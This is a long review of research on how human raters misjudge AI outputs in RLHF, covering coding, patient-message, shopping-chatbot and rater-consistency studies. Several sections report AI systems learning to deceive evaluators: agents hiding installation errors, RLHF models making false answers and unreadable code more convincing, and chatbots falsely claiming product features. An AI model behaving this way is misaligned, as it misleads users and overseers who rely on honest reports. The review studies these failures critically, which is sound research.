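This study is especially relevant to RLHF because its comparisons resemble preference pairs. It also tested existing reward models, whose preferences didn't accurately predict which plans would help people either. Those models weren't trained on the study's comparisons, so the result doesn't show that the users' errors caused the models' errors, and both could favour brevity for separate reasons.

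In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to solve as many small coding tasks as they could. Some had no AI help. The others used one of several models from that period, either through a chat window or through autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types. The researchers timed each task and recorded how often people accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat. Afterwards, participants rated the AI's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

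The paper's abstract says that preferences "do not correlate" with performance. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the mismatch comes mainly from one model, Meta's CodeLlama-34b. The table combines results for chat and autocomplete, except for acceptance rates, which exist only for autocomplete.

| Model | Change in time per task, against 400 seconds without AI | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Helpfulness out of 10 |
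|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 4.19 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 5.09 |

Programmers worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller CodeLlama model, yet they accepted fewer of its suggestions and rated it less helpful. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure, which is consistent with preferences tracking performance. Several of the differences could also be due to chance, including the one between the two CodeLlama models' acceptance rates and the time that CodeLlama-34b saved. The comparison still shows how an irrelevant annoyance can lower a rating. CodeLlama-34b took about ten seconds to answer in chat, twice as long as the other models, and some participants complained about the wait even though it didn't noticeably slow their work.

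Whether programmers kept a suggestion was a better signal than whether they accepted it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b lasted longer than those from CodeLlama-7b, in line with the task times. A minute is a short time, but this measure at least depends on the person having tried to use the code.

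### Code that another developer had to change

In all the studies described so far, the people who gave the ratings also did the reading or the work. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) used separate later readers in *Echoes of AI*. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, with or without AI assistants such as GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. In the second, 75 new developers each had to extend one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI. They hadn't watched the code being written, so they had to work from the files alone. Most participants in both phases were professional developers.

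AI assistance in the first phase made no clear difference to the second. Developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend code written with AI and 173 minutes to extend code written without it, but individual times varied so much that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.56; 95% confidence interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code). CodeHealth, an automated score for how maintainable code is, averaged 8.49 out of 10 after changes to the AI-assisted code and 8.44 after changes to the rest, which wasn't a significant difference either.

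Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to detect a medium-sized effect. With 75, they could reliably detect only a large one. Completion times were imprecise, because about half of all participants took breaks and many had to estimate their working time afterwards. The study is decent evidence that AI assistance did not make code drastically harder to maintain, but it provides little evidence about smaller effects.

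Nobody in the study compared or rated the solutions. The closest measure was a questionnaire on how productive people felt during their own task. Among regular AI users, those who worked with an assistant in the first phase felt more productive by an estimated 1.71 standard deviations. The study found no such benefit for the people who inherited their code, for whom the estimate was negative but too uncertain to show the direction of the effect. How productive the first developer felt therefore gave little indication of the second developer's experience, although feeling productive is a judgement about one's own work and not about the code.

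The study also touches on misplaced comments. In the first phase, 79% of developers with AI added comments to the code, compared with 54% of those without it. Borg and colleagues say AI-generated comments are often noise of limited value to human readers, but they didn't test whether these comments helped or confused the developers in the second phase. The effect of a single line like "All 8 steps run end-to-end" would be hard to detect in a total completion time anyway, because it might delay a maintainer by a few minutes in a task of two or three hours.

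Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, and no participant handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The developers steered the assistants and could clean up their output, so the result may not hold for agents that now write entire pull requests without a developer steering them.

### Replies to patients

Researchers mostly ask clinicians to rate AI-drafted replies to patients. A clinician can judge a reply's accuracy, but the patient has to read it and decide what to do. The review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study of 195 questions from a public online forum, in which health professionals preferred a chatbot's answer to a physician's in 78.6% of evaluations. The review notes that patients didn't rate the answers, that the chatbot's were much longer, and that the study didn't measure any effect on health.

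In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024), six clinicians scored replies to 59 patient messages for information quality and empathy. Thirty laypeople then rated their satisfaction with two sets of replies to the same messages: the original clinician replies and those from the AI system the six clinicians had scored highest, a Stanford tool tested in January 2024. Laypeople gave the AI replies 3.96 out of 5 and the clinician replies 3.05.

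Kim and colleagues conclude that laypeople's satisfaction didn't always match clinicians' judgement. Laypeople were most satisfied with the AI's replies to heart patients, whereas clinicians scored its replies on hormonal conditions highest. But laypeople's satisfaction differed little between the two, at 4.09 for heart replies and 4.00 for hormonal ones, which is well within the margin of error. Laypeople were also asked about satisfaction and clinicians about quality, so even a clear disagreement could arise because the two words mean different things. Clinicians also disagree with each other, which complicates such comparisons further. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages*, 16 primary care physicians rated AI and human replies, and their agreement on whether a draft was usable was close to zero.

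Length may account for part of the laypeople's preference. The AI's replies averaged 1,471 characters and the clinicians' averaged 254. Among the clinicians' replies, longer ones got higher satisfaction scores. Length made no clear difference among the AI's replies, but nearly all of those were long. The laypeople had not written the patient messages themselves and had no stake in the answers, and nobody checked what they had understood or would have done next.

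Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients in real clinics record how clinicians use the drafts, but not how patients use the replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Raters often judged the drafts as good as clinicians' own replies or better, but in live trials clinicians used few of them and edited nearly all of those before sending. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes one trial in which staff used an average of 20% of the drafts. Replying took as long as before, but staff reported a lower workload and less exhaustion.

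The drafts got high ratings in a simulated test, but clinicians didn't use them often in practice. A clinician can have good reasons to set aside a well-written draft, such as knowing something about the patient that the AI didn't. The staff may also have been right that the drafts made work less tiring, since answering messages takes effort as well as time. But a developer who had only the ratings would have expected clinicians to use far more of the drafts.

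### Who the readers were

The table lists the main studies by who judged the output and whose understanding or work the researchers measured.

| Study | Models | Who judged | Who took the test or did the work | Did the two agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4 | Crowdworkers | The same people | Not on human against AI summaries; weakly otherwise |
| Ash and colleagues | GPT-4 | Survey respondents | The same people | Yes |
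| Guidroz and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Survey respondents | The same people | Yes, on average |
| *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* | Various language models | Users | The same people | No |
| Mozannar and colleagues | CodeLlama, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | Programmers | The same people | Partly |
| Borg and colleagues | Coding assistants from late 2024 | Nobody rated the code | Other developers | No ratings to compare |
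| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4 and a Stanford tool | Clinicians and laypeople | Nobody | No outcome to compare |
| Im and Färber | GPT-4o-mini | Scientists from other fields | Nobody | No outcome to compare |

Only Borg and colleagues measured a different reader's work. Kim and colleagues used different judges but didn't test understanding. The other studies with an outcome compared two measures taken from the same people. Mismatches between those measures are evidence that a person's rating can miss what that same person learned or achieved. This is a separate problem from a rater knowing things that a later reader doesn't. The two problems could add to each other, but none of these studies had raters judge an output while seeing its conversation and then tested new readers who saw only the output.

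The models are also old, so GPT-4's summaries from these experiments are a poor guide to how well current models explain medicine or law. The findings about ratings may last longer because they depend partly on what people notice when they read, which changes more slowly than the models do.

None of the studies trained a reward model on its ratings, so they can't show how much of a mismatch would reach a policy.

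## What do raters miss when they judge before the consequences appear?

A rating can also be wrong because it comes too early. A shopper may give a friendly chatbot top marks right after talking to it, then discover a week later that their new television lacks a feature the chatbot promised. The rater and the user are the same person here, but they rated the chatbot before they had the evidence to judge it.

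Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on ratings given before and after the outcome, then had people use them. Their paper, *RLHS*, is named after their proposed remedy, "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation".

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of a shop's three sets has it. Liang and colleagues score the customer's decision with a simple utility rule:

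- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a product with the feature scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The best buy scores 1, and paying twice as much as necessary scores 0.5.

The *foresight value* is the utility that the customer expects after talking to the AI. The *hindsight value* is the utility that follows from the customer's decision, as estimated by a separate model of the world. Both average over the situations the customer might be in, but they take the probabilities from different places:

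foresight value = sum over situations s of (customer's probability of s) × (expected utility in s)

hindsight value = sum over situations s of (world model's probability of s) × (expected utility in s)

If the chatbot admits that no set has 8K, the customer buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it claims that one set does, and the customer is 95% sure that this is true (an invented figure), the foresight value of buying that set is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. The false claim raises the foresight value by changing the customer's belief, but the set still doesn't have 8K, so the hindsight value is −1.

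A customer who rates the conversation at this point will probably prefer the false answer. Training on such ratings makes false answers more likely, even though nobody intended this.

### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues generated shopping scenarios in ten product categories. Each scenario had three products. Every product had a price and eight features, though the listing could leave a feature unspecified. The chatbot saw all of this information, but the customer had to ask for it.

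Liang and colleagues used 10,000 preference pairs to train two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both with a reward model and with DPO. The preferences came from a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, not from humans. It played a customer who talked to two shops' chatbots, decided what to buy and chose the shop with the more satisfying service. In the hindsight version, the simulated customer chose between the shops after seeing whether the purchase met the requirement.

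When the reward model was trained on immediate ratings, the Llama-2 chatbot's satisfaction score averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customer's utility averaged −0.71. When the reward model was trained on hindsight ratings, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility was higher, at 0.18. The pattern was similar when the chatbots recommended restaurants or online courses.

The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each person one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a Llama-3 chatbot trained with DPO on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with DPO on hindsight ratings. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these choices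 to calculate the regret rate.

| Chatbot's training | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The first ratings differed by only 0.05, which is well within chance for groups of this size, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, first ratings also did not correlate significantly with how well their decisions turned out, though they did among people who used the other chatbot.

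Most people would rate a chatbot lower on learning that it had misled them, so the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 is less surprising than it looks. The differences in utility and regret are better evidence because they depend on what people bought and whether they wanted to keep it.

But participants didn't spend their own money or take a television home. The study took about five minutes, the researchers set the requirements, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance. The 200 participants also shared only ten scenarios, so their results are less independent than if each person had faced a different one, and the paper's very small p-values probably overstate how certain the results are.

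The simulated raters are another weak point. Liang and colleagues checked them by having 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios, and the majority agreed with Llama-3.1-70B's choice of shop every time. Ten matches out of ten are encouraging but compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%.

The comparison also favors the hindsight method, because raters in the immediate condition could not check the chatbot's claims, although some real raters can. The raters of search answers described earlier had reference notes on screen and would probably have caught a false claim about 8K without waiting for an outcome. Hindsight matters most where no such notes could exist, for example when the quality of advice depends on what happens after someone follows it.

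### Simulating the outcome

Waiting for real outcomes would slow down training, and it would be wrong to let people follow bad medical or financial advice just to collect better ratings. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome:

1. The policy talks to a real or simulated user.
2. The user makes a decision.
3. A language model, acting as the world model, predicts what happens next.
4. The rater sees the prediction and then judges the conversation.

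The resulting preference pairs go into training in the usual way. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulator's predictions are sometimes wrong. A chatbot can change what the customer believes about a television, but as long as the simulator doesn't read the conversation, its errors don't depend on the chatbot's wording, and the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

This argument is right about wording, but the chatbot also influences which product the customer buys. It could learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. One of the paper's scenarios can show how large an error would have to be. The customer needs 8K and has these choices:

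| Television | Price | 8K resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | Yes |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | Yes |

Suppose 30% of sets like B have 8K. Buying B has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.40. Buying C has a utility of 1 if B lacks 8K and 1,010 / 1,438 = 0.70 if B has it, for an average of 0.91, so C is the better recommendation.

If the simulator puts the chance at 60%, B scores 0.20 and C scores 0.82, so training still favours C despite the large error. C stays ahead until the estimate reaches about 87%. At 90%, B scores 0.80 and C scores 0.73, so the chatbot would learn to recommend B, which usually disappoints people. Collecting more simulated outcomes wouldn't help, since each would come from the same wrong estimate. The method can therefore tolerate a moderately inaccurate simulator, but not one that gives a very high probability to the wrong outcome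 when that outcome decides the ranking.

Raters who see simulated consequences are most likely to approve bad advice when the simulator and the policy share factual errors. If both treat an ineffective supplement as effective, the policy will recommend it, the simulator will predict that the user feels better, and the rater will approve. Liang and colleagues partly tested this by using the chatbot's own model, Llama-2-7B, as the simulator. Utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings. This is good evidence that a weak simulator can still help. But whether a television has 8K is a narrow question, and the test didn't target cases in which the small model was wrong about the world.

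#### What the simulated outcome leaves out

The rater is also limited to judging the part of the outcome that the simulation reveals. In one failure the paper reports, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A ($950) and B ($770) both had them, but the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings called A "the only option that meets your requirement", and the customer bought A.

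Under the utility rule this gets a decent score of 770 / 950 = 0.81, and the customer would learn only that A did have adjustable racks, not that B would have saved them $180. Liang and colleagues describe the chatbot as withholding information, though its statement was also false. They tested a version in which the rater sees all the hindsight information, but people rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

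#### Outcomes that are years away

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the rater needs to see. Their formula for utility gives less weight to later events, multiplying each step's reward by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. If the rater sees N steps of the outcome, the error in comparing two policies is at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

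With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, longer hindsight quickly lowers this limit, from 18 when N is 0 to about 6.3 when N is 10 and about 0.09 when N is 50. With γ = 0.99, the limit is still about 120 when N is 50, because distant consequences matter almost as much as immediate ones and so take much longer to become negligible.

The proof covers the error from stopping early but not the simulator's mistakes, which could well grow as it predicts further ahead. Predicting whether a television has 8K is easy compared with predicting how a career choice will turn out in ten years, and a developer couldn't check the career prediction before using it in training. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage processes will need more adaptive simulation, which they leave to future work.

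### Raters who couldn't see or check everything

Two papers from 2024 had already studied raters with too little information, but in both, the raters were limited by what they could see or had time to check.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed mathematically what happens when the AI sees everything but the rater sees only part of it. In their model, the rater forms beliefs about the hidden part and prefers whatever seems best given those beliefs. RLHF then trains the policy to look good to the rater. Lang and colleagues predicted two failures, which they illustrated with an AI agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log of messages:

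- *Deceptive inflation* means making the rater overestimate the result. The agent tries to install a package and hides any error messages. An unsuspicious rater prefers the clean log to one with a visible error, so the agent learns to hide errors.
- *Overjustification* means correcting the rater's underestimate at too high a price. A successful installation normally leaves no message, and a suspicious rater may assume that the agent skipped it. The agent learns to produce a long log as proof, even though the rater would rather not have to read one.

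Lang and colleagues studied the case where the same events always produce the same observations. They proved that a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't must show at least one of these two failures, deceptive inflation or overjustification, when compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it. The result also covers DPO.

"12%, not 14%" looks a little like overjustification. The words "not 14%" show the manager that the assistant made the correction, but they confuse the colleague. The comparison isn't exact, because Lang and colleagues' model has only one person, who is also the one harmed when the agent wastes effort on proof.

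Lang and colleagues also considered a remedy that doesn't require simulating the future: giving the learning algorithm information about what the rater could see and would have believed. In small simulations, this method found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. But a developer would have to know the rater's beliefs, and even perfect knowledge of them may not be enough. If two outcomes always look identical to the rater, no number of comparisons will reveal which one the rater would prefer.

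The second paper tested real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators three minutes to check a model's answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. They compared models before and after RLHF and counted how often people accepted wrong answers:

| Task and reward used in training | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
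|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues found that after training, models' accuracy barely improved, but people approved their answers more often. The models' false arguments became more consistent, and their invented evidence more convincing. Their incorrect programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed. Code that is harder to read would also be a problem for later maintainers, although the study didn't include them.

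These results now look much weaker as evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models had never seen the passages. The model answering the questions saw passages cut so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. It couldn't learn to be right, and the reward model couldn't have recognised a right answer, so there was little to learn except how to sound persuasive.

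Chandna and colleagues reran the passage task with the general reward model, supplying the full text and switching to a newer model that could read it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. But they changed several things at once, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy had already disappeared with the newer model and the shortened passages. They didn't repeat the study with people or rerun the other two settings.

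Wen's team replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that shortened inputs are common in practice and that hiding the passage imitates people who have no time to read it. The second point is reasonable for hurried raters, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. The programming result may be more reliable. Chandna and colleagues found shortened inputs there too, but would be "somewhat surprised" if these explained most of the effect.

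Wen and colleagues showed that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models, but not that a well-built training process would have the same effect. The rerun also suggests a remedy that takes less work than simulation for some tasks. If the missing evidence already exists, as the passage did, the developer can show it to the judge.

### Ratings after real use

Research since *RLHS* has given more support to its account of the problem than to its proposed solution, hindsight ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) used the same kind of marketplace scenarios, along with 2,400 new ones, and found that RLHF made models more indifferent to the truth. One habit it measured was paltering, or misleading people with true statements. Its results don't show whether hindsight ratings would fix the problem.

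Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected delayed ratings from real users. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that prompted them to rate conversations with AI chatbots, then to rate them again when they opened an email on a related subject. They rated 71 conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. The overall change in trust was just significant (p = 0.045), while changes in accuracy, relevance, clarity and harmfulness ratings were not significant.

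With eight people and five measures, one result with a p-value just under 0.05 could easily be due to chance. A related email doesn't prove that the person had acted on the advice. Most of the conversations (69%) were about homework. Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that they had no objective outcomes, so a lower rating might reflect better judgement or only hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that a result was obvious. The study shows that delayed ratings can be collected, but provides little evidence of how often they would change a preference pair.

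*Who's in Charge?* (2026) draws on over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations that an AI classifier flagged because they might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was much lower where users had acted on the AI's advice in ways they seemed to regret, but it was again above average where users had adopted false beliefs. A later rating may therefore still be wrong if the user never discovers the mistake.

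The same paper tested whether this bias also appears in a reward model. The researchers generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts and picked the reply that an Anthropic reward model scored highest. This did not substantially change the rate of harmful replies of this kind. The reward model had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the users' bias. A flaw in raw user ratings may therefore be weaker in a developer's reward model.

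*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a form of hindsight that arrives sooner, the user's next message. If a user complains "I said YES or NO only", the model recalculates how likely each word of its earlier reply is given the complaint, and training discourages the words that became less likely. This needs no simulator, but it depends on the user noticing the fault during the conversation, and the manager had no complaint about "12%, not 14%".

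*Position* (2026) argues that training still relies on preference labels from single sessions, and that these labels reward replies that feel supportive at the time. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes measuring users over longer periods and using the results in training.

### When the consequences fall on somebody else

One participant in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy and confidently emailed the answer to coworkers. The participant learned of the mistake only when a coworker replied that the policy had been repealed.

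The colleague could correct the participant because the mistake was a matter of fact. A reader puzzled by "12%, not 14%" might never write back, and the manager could reread the report a week later and still find the sentence clear. The experiments with hindsight, hidden information and time limits change when a person judges or what that person can see, but not who reads the text.

Simulation could in principle cover the colleague too. The simulator would have to predict how she understands the report, and the utility rule would have to count her confusion as well as the manager's satisfaction. Liang and colleagues' rule counts only the user's own outcome. The simulated colleague would also have to read the report without seeing the conversation, because the conversation shows where the 14% came from.

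## How consistent are raters, and do they err in the same direction?

Disagreement between raters is the easiest kind of rating error to see, and researchers have measured it since the early RLHF projects. Shared mistakes are harder to find because they don't produce disagreement.

### How often raters agree

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers and hired raters picked the best of four texts. The researchers' picks matched the hired raters' picks 38% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts and 44% of the time on a sentiment task. Random guessing would match 25% of the time on either task.

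Later projects mostly measured how often two people preferred the same output from a pair, where guessing would give 50% agreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other no more often overall. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, 80% of the easiest, and 95% of the pairs they had discussed. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group hired without a screening test agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%.

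Later studies found similar rates of agreement. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students agreed 70% of the time on which reply was more helpful but 86% of the time on which was more harmless, so agreement depends partly on the question. In 2026, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs.

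Many papers also report *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the research reports, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.43. Kappa ranged from 0.50 for law and regulation to 0.35 for the arts. *RAVEL* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 0.71, for 36 writing experts who scored texts by AI models. Each expert scored nine texts written to the same instruction, which may have helped them keep to one standard.

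Both measures can mislead when raters choose one option much more often than the others. For *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Kappa was still 0, because someone who accepted every pair without looking would have agreed with the second person just as often.

Most disagreements in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) were about whether two research ideas were tied. People comparing the ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one person saw a tie and the other preferred one of the ideas.

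Different kinds of disagreement can also produce the same agreement rate. Suppose every rater independently picks the more popular output 84% of the time. Two raters then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73, close to InstructGPT's rate. But the rate is also 0.73 if all raters agree on 46% of the pairs and toss a coin for the rest, since 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73. Collecting more ratings per pair would soon identify the popular choice in the first case, but it wouldn't help with the coin-toss pairs in the second, because they have no popular choice.

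For the same reason, a model can match raters more often than they match each other. If each rater picks the popular choice 84% of the time, two raters agree 73% of the time, but a model that always predicts the popular choice matches a new rater 84% of the time. The study of research reports treats its 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound for models trained on its labels. Its own model reached 65.7% and may have more room to improve than the paper suggests.

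### When raters disagree with themselves

Raters can't reliably agree with each other if their own judgments change from one day to the next. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. With such a small sample, the true rate could easily be under 60% or over 75%. Choices of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested models only on pairs where someone had chosen "much better".

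People may be more consistent when they describe outputs than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then later scored some of the pairs again, shown in the opposite order. Of 24 repeated judgements of overall similarity, 16 matched the first, and the average change was a third of a point.

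Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that carelessness does not fully explain this instability. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect raters do the same and looked for evidence in two public datasets.

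One dataset was PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In PRISM, 1,500 people talked to AI models and scored each reply with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show people the number. The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was, from 0 to 100.

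Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar items that the same person had scored and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 of 683 pairs (20%) inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

They then narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, and sorted these into four categories. The table calls their "measurement artifact" category "measurement error" to avoid confusion with artefacts in the sense of saved outputs.

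| Category | What it means | One person's scores for the same answer | Cases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real preference but has to answer | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot, depending on what comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | 33.1 |
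| Measurement error | The person misreads the answer or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person cares about the issue but hasn't made up their mind | A reply agreeing with a political opinion about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 | 22.0 |

The researchers used their judgement to choose the category that seemed to fit each case best. They considered the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether different standards of quality could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the case. A neutral reply about Kanye West could seem balanced one day and evasive the next, so they called that preference constructed. They couldn't think of any preference that would explain the scores for the greeting.

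Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, and they take the link between content and category as a sign that the categories capture something real. But they used the type of content to do the sorting, so a strong link was almost guaranteed. They acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking, and that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently.

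### Were the repeated ratings really repeats?

The 44 cases can't show how often raters contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues chose them for their large gaps. Kirk and colleagues had looked at a different set of PRISM cases, coincidentally also 44, in which one person scored identical answers, and had not selected them for inconsistency. The median gap between scores was 1 point and the average was 5.8. These figures probably overstate raters' consistency, because most of the identical answers came from related models replying to the same message and were on screen together.

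Most of the original 136 PRISM pairs weren't exact repeats either. The prompts matched in all but one pair, but the answers were identical in only 65. The answers in the other 71 pairs differed at least slightly and may have deserved different scores.

The total is also uncertain. An appendix table counts 43,933 PRISM pairs, rather than 683, at what appears to be the same similarity threshold, and 55% of them are inconsistent, rather than 20%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It also reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own similar pairs, which fits the larger count better. If that count includes different models' answers to the same prompt, large gaps are to be expected.

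#### What else was on the screen

PRISM's design is another possible explanation for some of the 44 cases. At the start of a conversation, people saw replies from up to four different models. The model they scored highest then continued the conversation, giving two replies at every turn, and these would sometimes have been identical.

In one of the nine PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues print, a person wrote "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", and the same reply got scores of 100 and 50. Ghafouri and colleagues describe such scores as coming from different occasions. But few people would type that exact sentence in two separate conversations, so the two identical replies may well have appeared side by side, and the person may have moved one slider and ignored the other. An untouched slider records a 50, and Kirk and colleagues report a spike in the data at exactly that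 score. Four of the nine cases include a 50.

The person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 must have seen it on at least two screens, because PRISM never showed three replies from the same model at once. If those screens began different conversations, the other replies probably differed, since the software picked the models at random. The person may also have used the slider to choose a model to talk to, so that a 10 meant "not this one".

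These are guesses, but someone could check them because PRISM links each score to a conversation and a turn. If the other replies changed the score, the greeting would be an example of context affecting how people rate identical text, not of a person without preferences.

Scores also add noise. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts making aesthetic judgements agreed more when they chose between two items than when they scored items separately. On a five-point scale, one expert's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65. The 2019 project had stopped using 1-to-10 scores because they made it hard to tell how well raters were doing.

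People's scores can contradict their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 psychology study by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, in which people chose one gamble but put a higher value on the other. Since reward models usually learn from choices, a 15-point shift in a slider rating doesn't necessarily mean a preference pair would be mislabeled.

#### Similar requests that deserved different scores

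The PluriHarms figure has a simpler problem. All 673 observations come from just seven pairs of requests, each scored by up to 100 people, and the two requests in a pair were never identical. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that only three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and that in the other four, one request should get a higher harm score.

One of those four pairs, for example, compares a question about how a school records grades with a question about which personal details it keeps on its students. Someone who scored the question about personal details 20 points higher did what the researchers considered right, but their scores still count as one of the 240 inconsistent cases. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 are like this.

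The stricter count, which leaves 78 of the 673 observations (12%), is more convincing. In 47 of these, a rater gave scores more than 30 points apart to two versions of the same request. In the other 31, the rater scored the milder request as clearly more harmful. People sometimes give very different scores to nearly the same text, but these datasets don't support a rate as high as 36%. PluriHarms raters judged requests, not AI outputs, so it isn't clear how much of this would apply to preference pairs.

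### Do raters lean the same way?

Two of the PluriHarms pairs show why the direction of errors matters more than their size. One pair is about how to find weaknesses in an app, and the other is about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. A similar share of people gave two scores more than 30 points apart, 22% for the app and 24% for the reactor.

For the app, the gaps went both ways and almost cancelled out, with average scores of 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. On average, raters found the version that mentions ignoring alarms more harmful than the one that mentions suppressing automatic shutdown, and a larger group would probably have found the same. But a single researcher judged the two requests equivalent, and the raters may have had good reason to disagree.

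Ghafouri and colleagues make the broader claim that less consistent raters judge content to be less harmful. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave scores that averaged 13 points lower than the other half's. The researchers measured inconsistency differently here, by calculating how much each person's scores varied among requests on the same theme, such as privacy or harm to children, compared with random sets of that person's scores.

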